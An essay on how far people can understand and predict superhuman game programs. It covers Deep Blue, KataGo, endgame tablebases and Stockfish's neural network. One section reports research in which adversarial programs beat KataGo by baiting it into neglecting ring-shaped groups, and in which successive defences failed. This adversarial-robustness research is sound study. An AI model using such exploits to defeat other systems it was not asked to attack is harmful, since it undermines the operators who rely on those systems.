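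Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would play in every position could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play nearly as well as Deep Blue, so they could not predict all its moves.

Yudkowsky argues that Deep Blue's makers still knew that it chose moves for how well they would help it win, so they could expect it to steer the game towards positions that were good for it. He calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

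A person can be more certain that Deep Blue will win than of the moves it will play. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

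For example, suppose you give a 1 per cent chance in every position to a move that looks to you like a terrible blunder, in case Deep Blue's search has found an advantage in it that you missed. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 33 per cent chance of playing at least one of these moves (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and nearly all of them will be real blunders. Deep Blue will play one only if its search has rated it above every alternative.

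So if Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you should suspect that the move is better than you realised and expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you should instead expect to win sooner.

This rule fits the rook move in game 1 poorly, because a bug made Deep Blue behave something like RandomBlue for that one move. Silver thinks Kasparov took the move for a sign of hidden depth. If so, he was reasoning as the rule recommends. The rule should therefore allow for faults. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bug occurs once in 1,000 moves and then picks any of 20 legal moves with equal probability. The chance that it produces this particular move is 1 in 20,000. If you think the chance that Deep Blue has a good reason for such an ugly move is 1 in 100,000, a bug is five times as likely. If you trust the machine enough to put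 that chance at 1 in 1,000, a good reason is 20 times as likely. Hsu's team had been dealing with the bug for a month, so they had much more reason than Kasparov to suspect one.

Kasparov's resignation in game 2 shows how a player can lose half a point by trusting a strong machine. Nunn marks Deep Blue's 44th move as an error and gives a way for Kasparov to draw after it. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a human, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

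### How much does the principle rule out?

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader's comment on the page objects that a person could do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true in theory, but at one position per second, without breaks, 20 billion positions would take more than 600 years, so the principle still holds for a person working within the time limits of a game. Someone with a second Deep Blue could run the program, but because of timing differences between its processors, it might choose a different move.

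The principle also applies only to complete prediction. If you can predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves, you may still play much worse than it does, because the tenth may be the one that wins the game. Many chess moves are easy to predict, such as recapturing a piece or making the only legal move. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, but it means that the builders of a superhuman player give up less ability to predict its moves than the principle may suggest.

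A machine's mistakes can be easier to predict than its good moves. The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* describes a blocked position in which White is two rooks behind but safe as long as it leaves the wall of pawns closed, because Black's rooks and bishop are stuck behind it. Most computers of the time would have captured one of the rooks with a pawn, opening the wall and losing the game. Someone who knows that a program counts material and cannot search far enough to find Black's breakthrough can predict this capture. Her prediction doesn't make her a stronger player, because copying the program's move would mean playing worse than she already can.

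Hsu knew that Deep Blue had such weaknesses. He told the newspaper that grandmasters had the advantage in some kinds of positions and that "we don't know how to program such positions yet", though he would not say much about which ones. The team could therefore predict in some detail where the machine would go wrong, but could not fix it.

People may still be able to explain a move afterwards. In 1996, Kasparov could not see how Deep Blue would recover its pawn, but he understood the point once he knew the moves. Following a good line is much easier than finding it among billions. But people can explain a move this way only if the reason for it fits into one or a few lines, as it did there.

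The principle also doesn't apply where people already know the best play. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because any attentive adult can play it perfectly, and Arbital makes an exception for games this simple. Chess endings with few pieces are a partial exception. Endgame tablebases give the correct result for each position, but a person who has to look up the move is relying on a machine to find it.

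### Can people at least be sure that it will win?

Deep Blue's makers knew from their code that the machine selected moves by their value for winning, but they could not tell from the code how often it would win. For that they relied on test games, which left them unsure before the 1996 match. Campbell told Scientific American that he had felt strongly that the machine would be as good as Kasparov, but that it was hard to see how their different strengths and weaknesses would match up.

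Today's Go programs are much further ahead of people, so confidence in them ought to be safer. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that is free to download, combines search with a neural network that learned by playing millions of games against itself. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, it is far stronger than the best human players.

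In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Vinge's principle does not rule out this kind of machine-aided prediction.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired version. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

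| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the second attacker |
|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware. More search helped KataGo, but not nearly enough to make it safe. For most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

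The attacker had found a blind spot in KataGo by playing against it. It was not a better Go player than KataGo, since it lost to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

People could use the blind spot too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine could beat KataGo because he could predict that it would neglect a ring-shaped group, even though he did not know what its network was computing and could not have predicted most of its moves.

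A defender of Vingean uncertainty could reply that KataGo was never as strong as people thought. It is plainly weaker than an amateur in positions with ring-shaped groups, so nobody should have been confident that it would win there. That is fair, but it makes the principle much less useful. Before anybody found the attack, all the usual evidence of strength indicated that KataGo would beat any human. If "strong" has to mean strong against every possible opponent, people can't be sure that a program is strong, so they can't rely on its strength to predict that it will win.

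### Repairing KataGo

The weakness was harder to fix than it first seemed, even though human players can explain to a novice how to defend a ring-shaped group. From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

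Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and added two of their own. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained over nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. The other used a different type of neural network. They then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defended program | Search per move | Games won by the new attacker |
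|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four attackers in the table captured ring-shaped groups. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. That attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat that version of KataGo by hand in March 2024, though it played with almost no search. The game is recorded on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

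The defences had some success. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, notes that the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. An attacker trained from an early stage against the nine-round program won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computing power. But new attacks kept working, often after training that took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. The May 2024 network was the most recent version of KataGo the team attacked, so their results do not show how well later versions would resist attack.

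KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method failed on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a new attacker also beat it with rings. They concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause. They then suspected that the cause was training a program only against itself, since playing an opponent with the same weakness does little to teach it about rings, but they did not test that explanation.

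## Can a move be proved right and still make no sense to people?

KataGo could be badly wrong about a ring-shaped group partly because nobody could compare its estimate with the true result. In chess, people can make that comparison once only a few pieces are left. An endgame tablebase lists every position with those pieces, each with its correct result and usually the distance to the win. A program with a tablebase looks up the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best result, so it doesn't need a search or an evaluation function.

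Tablebase moves can baffle grandmasters, even though a tablebase ought to be the easiest chess-playing system to understand. The instructions for building one fit on a page, and they involve no training and no guesses about what makes a position good.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers call this method retrograde analysis. King and queen against king is a good example because it has few positions. The program has to consider only ten squares for Black's king, since every other square is a rotation or reflection of one of them. For each of those ten, there are at most 60 squares for White's king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements. The program lists each one twice, once for each player to move.

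It starts by marking every position in which Black is in checkmate, then works backward one ply at a time. The table below traces this process to one position. The table names squares by file and row, with rows numbered from White's side.

| Step | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Why the program marks the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Black is in checkmate |
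| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Moving the queen to d7 gives checkmate |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White mates after either |
| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | Moving the king to c6 reaches the position in step 2 |

The program marks a position with White to move if at least one move wins, and a position with Black to move if every legal move loses. The step number is the number of plies to checkmate if both sides play their best, so the last position is a forced mate in three plies.

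The program repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. In king and queen against king, no win takes longer than ten moves. Every position still unmarked is a draw, for example because Black can capture the queen.

Bigger endings depend on smaller ones. In queen against rook, White may capture the rook, and the program then looks up the result in the table for queen against king. Pawns add work because they can turn into other pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, a post on a free chess website, gives the example of an eight-piece ending in which each side has a rook, White has three pawns and Black has one. A program needs 175 eight-piece tables to get every position in that ending right.

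If the finished table has no errors, it settles every position in it. A second program can check for errors by comparing each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. For instance, a position listed as mate in three plies must have a move that leads to mate in two plies. Some tables ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Tables also leave out castling, which hardly ever matters so late in a game.

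Even the "best" move depends on what the table counts. In one position, White can take Black's rook and give mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give mate on the second. Both moves win, so neither is a mistake. A table that counts moves to mate ranks ignoring the rook first. Other tables count moves to conversion, which is the next capture or promotion that keeps the win, or mate if that comes first. Those tables rank taking the rook first.

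### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Complete tables exist for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 420 trillion positions with exactly seven. In August 2018, Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece set that engines now commonly use. According to Lichess' *7 piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the work took five months, and one of his computers had more than a terabyte of memory.

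The eight-piece tables on Lichess cover only positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those reached in real games. Lichess says complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

| Pieces | Longest known win, counted to mate | Longest known win, counted to conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 262 moves | 243 moves |
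| 7 | 549 moves | 517 moves |
| 8 | not known | 584 moves so far |

The difference between 549 and 584 doesn't show that the eighth piece added only 35 moves, because the first number counts moves to mate and the second counts moves to conversion. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) quotes the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, who found the 584-move win, on the problem with counting to mate. In the 549-move win, White spends the first six moves turning a pawn into a knight before the hard part begins. Counting to conversion leaves out such preliminaries.

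The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves of one of these long wins no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. He was surely exaggerating, since a grandmaster would at least see which moves lose a piece. But such wins can also arise in positions close to those from real games. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) discusses a position that could have arisen in a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov, in which White can force mate in 99 moves. White has a pawn to promote and rooks that can give check, but the only winning move is to move the king one square sideways. The post calls it "a move neither of us understands".

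### People against a perfect defender

Experts can get lost in much shorter wins. With a queen against a rook, White usually wins and never needs more than 35 moves to give mate. In the 1970s masters expected to win this ending against anyone. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories then computed a table of its roughly four million positions. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, calls this method "hammer and tongs".

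Thompson brought the table to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Two strong players, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen and tried to show how to win. They failed repeatedly and wanted to know the key ideas behind the machine's defence. Neither Thompson nor his program could provide them, because the table contained only positions and moves. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes at length an account of the scene by the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie.

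The American grandmaster Walter Browne played the same ending against Thompson's chess computer Belle. ChessBase dates the challenge to 1978, though other accounts say 1977. Browne started from a position in which perfect play wins the rook in 31 moves. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX writes that the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded a draw under the fifty-move rule. Browne studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

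Browne had clearly learned something, and at least part of it is called zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if he could pass but has to move and spoil his position. DavidMMIX describes the last 16 moves of the win as repeated zugzwang. A player who knows the word can aim for zugzwang in many different positions. Thompson's table includes all of those positions but does not label any of them as zugzwang.

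Two bishops against a knight is a harder ending. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published a defensive set-up that they thought would hold the draw for the knight. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to reach a capture or mate. In the 1980s John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, tried to master the ending by studying the database but did not fully succeed. Browne could start from a plan in the textbooks, but the books had got Roycroft's ending wrong, so he had to find the stages of the win himself among millions of correct moves.

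### Michie's human window

Michie argued that people can use a program's knowledge only if it is compact enough to remember and they can apply it without too much calculation. He called the range of programs that meet both conditions the human window.

Van Emden and Vellino work this out for the queen against rook ending. A program can store the answer to every position, or store only the rules of chess and search to the end of the game each time. It can also combine modest amounts of knowledge and searching. A chess expert might divide the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and write a short test for each. The program then searches only to the end of the current stage.

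| Program for queen against rook | What it stores | Work for each move | What goes wrong for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | about 4 million entries | one look-up | too much to remember, and no reasons given |
| Pure search | the rules of chess | lines of up to 35 moves by each side | far too much to calculate |
| Stages and tests | a short list of goals | a search to the next goal | nothing, if the list is short enough |

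Van Emden and Vellino say that a person could play the table's moves, because the table could be printed like a telephone directory. That is true only if the player has the printed table at the board. Someone who learned one entry a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 23 years to memorise the whole table.

Michie (1982) gives measurements for a smaller job, in which a computer had to classify positions with a rook against a knight.

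| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 7.67 milliseconds | 2,100 words |
| Look-up table | 1.12 milliseconds | 67,700 words |
| Decision tree made by a machine | 0.96 milliseconds | 2,500 words |

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. This one took up hardly more memory than the search program and was slightly faster than the table, so it was both small and fast. But it only classified positions, which is a much smaller task than playing the ending. Even a small tree can also be hard to understand. If its questions combine facts that no chess player would think of together, a person could follow it to the right answer and still not see why it works.

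Michie had practical reasons to care about this. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a mill that rolled hot slabs of steel into sheet, with operators standing by to overrule it. The operators couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was doing better than they would have. They learned to leave it alone, and then failed to step in when they needed to.

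### What is missing when every move is known to be best?

People understand a tablebase completely in two of the four senses set out at the start. They know how its makers built it, and they know the algorithm it runs, which is to look up the answer. They can predict its moves only by looking them up.

Reasons for a single move are harder to classify. When Deep Blue rejected a move, its team had to make it search again to find out why. With a tablebase, people can answer any "why not this move?" question immediately by looking up the result of that move. In the position from the Anand–Topalov game, the tablebase shows that only the king move wins.

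A player who asks why only that move wins can be given a proof, but the proof must answer every defence, so it grows quickly. In a ten-move win, Black replies nine times before mate, so if he has three possible replies each time, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 lines to check. Many lines lead to the same positions, which keeps the total below the size of the table, but this limit helps little because the table has four million entries. Kasparov could understand Deep Blue's pawn move in 1996 because one six-move line was enough to explain it. Nobody can learn much from 19,683 lines unless the same few ideas recur in them.

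The table has no way of grouping positions. The rule "drive the king to the edge" covers thousands of positions, and a player who knows it can make a sensible move in one he has never seen. He can also guess what would happen if the rook stood one square further away. A table entry is correct for only one position, so with the table he would have to look up another entry to find out.

Tables also leave out how difficult a position is for people, which a human teacher would point out. In a lost position, the best move in a table that counts moves to mate is the one that delays mate the longest. A human opponent may find that defence easy to beat and struggle against one that loses sooner. In a drawn position, every drawing move has the same value in the table, even if one of them sets a trap that most players would fall into.

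### Is there a shorter explanation?

Some people would expect that the missing ideas exist and that somebody could find them, and chess history gives this view some support. Long before tablebases, the Russian endgame expert Alexey Troitsky analysed two knights against a pawn, a win that can take 115 moves, and the French master André Chéron later extended his work. ChessBase reports that tablebases confirmed much of what they had found. If people could work out so much of that ending by hand, a long win is not necessarily incomprehensible.

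The tables also contain a lot of regularity. The compressed seven-piece set takes up about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. If wins, draws and losses were equally common and followed no pattern, recording the result alone would take about 1.6 bits per position. Compression exploits patterns, but a player might not recognise them, and 18 terabytes is still far more than a person could memorise.

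The opposite view, put in Michie's terms, is that for some endings no explanation is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use. The view would be false if it were only about length, since the rules of chess and the retrograde program fit on a few pages and together determine every entry in every tablebase. But nobody can play from those pages, because working out a move from them means rebuilding much of the table.

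A counting argument makes this look likely. Suppose a table lists 20 positions, each a win or a draw, so that it takes 20 bits to write out. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tables, but only 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so at least 99.9 per cent of the tables cannot be described in less than half their length. For larger tables the proportion is even higher. But chess tables aren't picked at random. They follow from a few simple rules, so they may be among the rare exceptions, and we can't tell from the counting whether their short descriptions are quick enough to use.

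Failed attempts don't prove the pessimists right either. In the 1980s some researchers called a subject an "ultra-complex domain" if experts had no effective concepts for it and could not construct any. They hoped that a machine could extract concepts from the complete database and give them to people. If that worked for two bishops against a knight, Roycroft's difficulties would show only that the ideas were hard for a person to find unaided.

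People can also win without being able to explain perfect play. Browne took 50 moves to win a position that could be won in 31. A method that wastes 19 moves can be much simpler than one that wastes none, so there may be a short set of rules for winning an ending even if there is none for winning it as fast as possible. Accepting a slower win helps most where several moves win, but it doesn't help in the Anand–Topalov position, where only one king move wins.

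The optimists are largely right about queen against rook, since a grandmaster learned to beat the perfect defender with some study. A dedicated player could perhaps learn the 517-move win as 26 stages of about 20 moves each. But each stage would need a goal that the player could recognise on reaching it, and the moves of these very long wins show little sign of such goals. The pessimists are probably right about at least some of these wins, although no one can rule out that someone will find a better idea.

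## What changed when Stockfish took on a neural network?

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, so an engine still has to search and estimate in all others. Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, relied on a hand-written evaluation function until August 2020, when they added a neural network. For almost three years the program contained both, and either could supply the scores for its alpha-beta search, so anyone could compare the two on the same position.

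### The hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's code is public. Its old evaluation, like Deep Blue's, was a sum of terms that people had named and defined. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists 13 terms in Stockfish 14.1, one of the versions that had both this evaluation and a neural network. "Material" adds up the pieces, with values that depend on where they stand. "Imbalance" rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops, and "mobility" counts the safe squares a piece can move to. "King safety" combines weak squares, the pawns that shelter the king and the enemy's attacking chances. "Winnable" lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, including queen against rook. Stockfish calculated each term separately for the middlegame and the endgame, then blended the two values according to the material left on the board.

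The terms made it easy to explain the score of a single position. If White was 0.8 ahead with equal material, a programmer could list the terms and find, say, that 0.5 came from mobility and 0.3 from king safety. Explaining a move was harder because, as with Deep Blue, the score behind it came from a position many plies away.

### How a change got into the program

A developer who wanted to add a term, or alter a number in one, had to show that the change won games. A system called Fishtest played the changed program against the unchanged one on volunteers' computers, and Stockfish's developers still work this way. They measure the difference in Elo points, the scale on which chess players have their ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

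1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. An advantage of 100 points means a score of 64 per cent, and an advantage of 2 points means 50.3 per cent. According to the Stockfish FAQ, measuring differences between top engines accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games.

Fishtest uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses as results come in and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. In a simplified version that ignores draws, the first hypothesis is that the changed program wins 50 per cent of its games, and the second is that it wins 51 per cent. A win is 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 times as likely. The test multiplies these ratios together, one for each game. The change passes if the product reaches 19 and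 fails if it falls to 1/19. When the second hypothesis is true, the test needs about 13,000 games on average.

The real test adds logarithms instead of multiplying, so its limits are +2.94 and −2.94. With these limits, a change that gains nothing has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) reprints the record of a change that passed two such tests, first with fast games and then with slower ones.

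| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 47,520 | 12,558 | 12,219 | 22,743 | about 2.5 Elo |
| Slower games | 123,756 | 31,996 | 31,497 | 60,263 | about 1.4 Elo |

This procedure doesn't require anyone to know why a change works. Suppose a developer raises the bonus for a rook on an open file because she thinks Stockfish is slow to use its rooks, and the change passes. She may be right. But the mobility term may have undervalued rooks and the larger bonus happened to make up for it, or the new scores may have led the search to examine moves in a better order. Any of these could produce a few hundred extra wins in 120,000 games. Fishtest doesn't test her explanation, so the change stays in the program even if she is wrong.

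So people didn't fully understand Stockfish even before it had a neural network. As with Deep Blue, they could say what each term stood for, but often could only guess why one number worked better than a slightly different one.

### How the network evaluates a position

The network came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 and called it an efficiently updatable neural network, which programmers abbreviate backwards as NNUE. Hisayori Noda built it into a version of Stockfish in 2019 to show that the idea could work, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Stockfish NNUE*.

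A network in a program like Stockfish has to be very fast, because the search needs tens of millions of scores a second. Nasu's design achieves this speed by taking advantage of how little a chess move changes the board. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the first version in detail.

Each input is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is my king on g1 and my knight on f3?" There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of other piece, since pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens can each be "mine" or "theirs". Each king square also has one unused input left over from shogi. That makes 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs. The network has two such lists, one from each king's point of view. Each list contains one "yes" for every piece on the board other than the kings, so there are at most 30.

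Each input has its own column of 256 weights. For each king, the program adds up the columns of all the "yes" inputs, along with 256 fixed starting values, to get 256 sums. This first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the rest of the network has about 17,500. Deep Blue's evaluation had 8,150 adjustable parameters.

When a knight moves from f3 to e5, only two answers in each list change, or three if it captures something. The program subtracts the column for the knight's old square, along with the column for any captured piece, and adds the column for the knight's new square, so it doesn't have to add up all the columns again. The example below uses three sums instead of 256, with invented weights. White's king is on g1, and the knight on f3 takes a pawn on e5.

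| | First sum | Second sum | Third sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Subtract "my knight on f3" (4, −2, 7) | −4 | +2 | −7 |
| Subtract "their pawn on e5" (−6, 1, 2) | +6 | −1 | −2 |
| Add "my knight on e5" (9, 3, −9) | +9 | +3 | −9 |
| After the move | 21 | 8 | −4 |

The program does this for both lists. When a king moves, the program has to rebuild that king's sums from scratch, because every question in the list includes the king's square. Chess for All Ages (2020) quotes a developer explaining this exception. According to cp4space, updating the sums takes about a tenth of the work of adding up the "yes" columns again, which itself takes about a thousandth of the work of multiplying out all 41,024 inputs.

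Before using these sums, the program replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 127 with 127. In the example, 21, 8 and −4 become 21, 8 and 0. The real network then passes its 2 × 256 numbers through two layers of 32 units each and a final unit that gives the score. Suppose the small network has only a final unit, with weights 3, −1 and 2. Its score was 3 × 10 − 4 + 2 × 14 = 54 before the capture and is 3 × 21 − 8 + 2 × 0 = 55 after it.

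Because negative sums like the −4 become 0, a piece's value in the network depends on what else is on the board, and nobody can look it up in a table. If another piece's column added 3 to the third sum and nothing to the others, that piece would have raised the score by 6 before the capture. After the capture, it would only lift the third sum from −4 to −1, which still becomes 0, so the score would not change.

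Anyone can check this arithmetic, and the input questions and final score have clear meanings. But the meaning of the 21 is unclear, because nobody defined the first sum the way people had defined the entries in Deep Blue's rook table. Training set its weights to whatever values made the final score more accurate.

The developers trained the first networks to predict the scores that Stockfish gave after a search with its hand-written evaluation. A search finds things that the evaluation does not detect from the current position alone, such as the loss of a queen three moves later. The network learned to estimate the result of such a search without carrying it out. Later networks learned from the scores of versions of Stockfish that already had a network. The most recent ones have used scores from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network.

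### From the first network to Stockfish 19

The developers added the network to Stockfish's main code on 6 August 2020. In the tests listed in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network beat the version with the hand-written evaluation by 93 Elo over 60,000 fast games, winning 24,193 and losing 8,543. With more time and processors, it won by 89 Elo over 40,000 games. It was stronger even though it searched only about half as many positions, roughly 50 million a second instead of 100 million on cp4space's figures. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, followed on 2 September. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points.

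At first the developers kept the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions, where it was faster and accuracy mattered less. They deleted it in the summer of 2023. The Stockfish wiki dates the deletion to August, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a clean-up "after removal of classical evaluation" on 13 July. A Lichess forum post, *SF wiki exploration*, quotes the wiki's estimate that the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, enough for the network to score about 81 per cent against it. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, gained up to 27 Elo over Stockfish 16, but it also had a new network design, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the deletion.

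The network changed what Stockfish's scores mean. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn, but the network's output is much less closely tied to material. The developers now scale the scores so that +1 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. They based this scale on games that Stockfish played against itself.

The network has also grown. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a version of the code from before the latest redesign, has 3,072 sums for each king instead of 256, followed by layers of 15 and 32 units. For Stockfish 18, the developers added a new kind of input, the threat input. Pohl's *Stockfish TI is coming* quotes their explanation that it represents a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second, such as a knight on f3 and an enemy pawn on e5. Stockfish 19, the next major release, uses a design called SFNNv16,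 which adds inputs for pairs of pawns and drops threat inputs that proved redundant. The developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, and Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18.

People put some chess knowledge back into the evaluation by hand when they chose to include attacks between pieces in the network's inputs. Hsu chose Deep Blue's features in much the same way, but in Stockfish, training sets all the values.

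### Does the network use the same concepts?

For a time, Stockfish had both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network, which let Pálsson and Björnsson compare the two. They took 100,000 positions at random from a set that Leela Chess Zero had generated. For each position they recorded the 13 hand-written terms, the hand-written score and the network's score, all without search. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 13 terms that came closest to the network's scores.

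Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values, a method for dividing up a joint result, to find out how much each term contributed. Suppose material alone accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in the scores, passed pawns (those with no enemy pawns in their way) alone for 20 per cent, and both together for 60 per cent. Material adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45. Passed pawns add 20 or 10, so their share is 15. With 13 terms there are billions of possible orders, so they estimated the averages from a sample.

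| Term | Share in the network's scores | Share in the hand-written scores |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| All 13 terms | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The hand-written shares add up to 1 because the hand-written score is the sum of these terms. The network's shares add up to about 0.75, which suggests that the terms account for three quarters of the variation in its scores. But Pálsson and Björnsson write elsewhere in the paper that a weighted sum of the terms explains less than half of that variation. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they were calculated differently. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves a good part of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

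They conclude that the network puts less weight on material, but the table is weak evidence for this. Material makes up 55 per cent of what the terms explain in the network's scores, compared with 57 per cent in the hand-written ones. The result for king safety is better supported, since its share drops from 8.6 to 2.5 per cent.

The network still takes the king's safety into account. Pálsson and Björnsson went through positions by hand in which the old formula and the network disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network was more realistic. The network was also better at judging forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even though some of these threats take several moves to carry out. The formula needed a search to find them. These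 findings fit the network's training, because the developers trained it to predict the result of a search.

Pálsson and Björnsson write that the network "clearly understands the idea of king-safety" and seems to have found a better way of assessing it. They don't say what that way is, and they couldn't have found out with their methods, because a regression can show that the old formula poorly matches the network's scores but not what the network calculates instead. King safety was also one of the "noisy" features that gave Deep Blue's team trouble, so the network may have replaced a formula that was never very good.

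They also looked inside the network using probes, which are simple models that try to read a concept from a network's numbers. All the terms were easier to read after the first layer than from the inputs. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable" but hardly rose for "space", which measures control of the centre. The network had therefore gone some way towards representing these concepts, although Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe reads a concept and how important that concept is.

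### Predicting where Stockfish goes wrong

A person can predict some of the network's behavior from its list of inputs, without knowing its weights. The 2020 version had no input for whether a king could still castle, so the network had to give the same score to two positions that differed only in this.

Blocked positions are a more serious case. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes one in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, that can't achieve anything. Black doesn't have to capture them and can move his king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call this a fortress. A person quickly sees that the position is a draw, but Stockfish scored it as a clear win for White.

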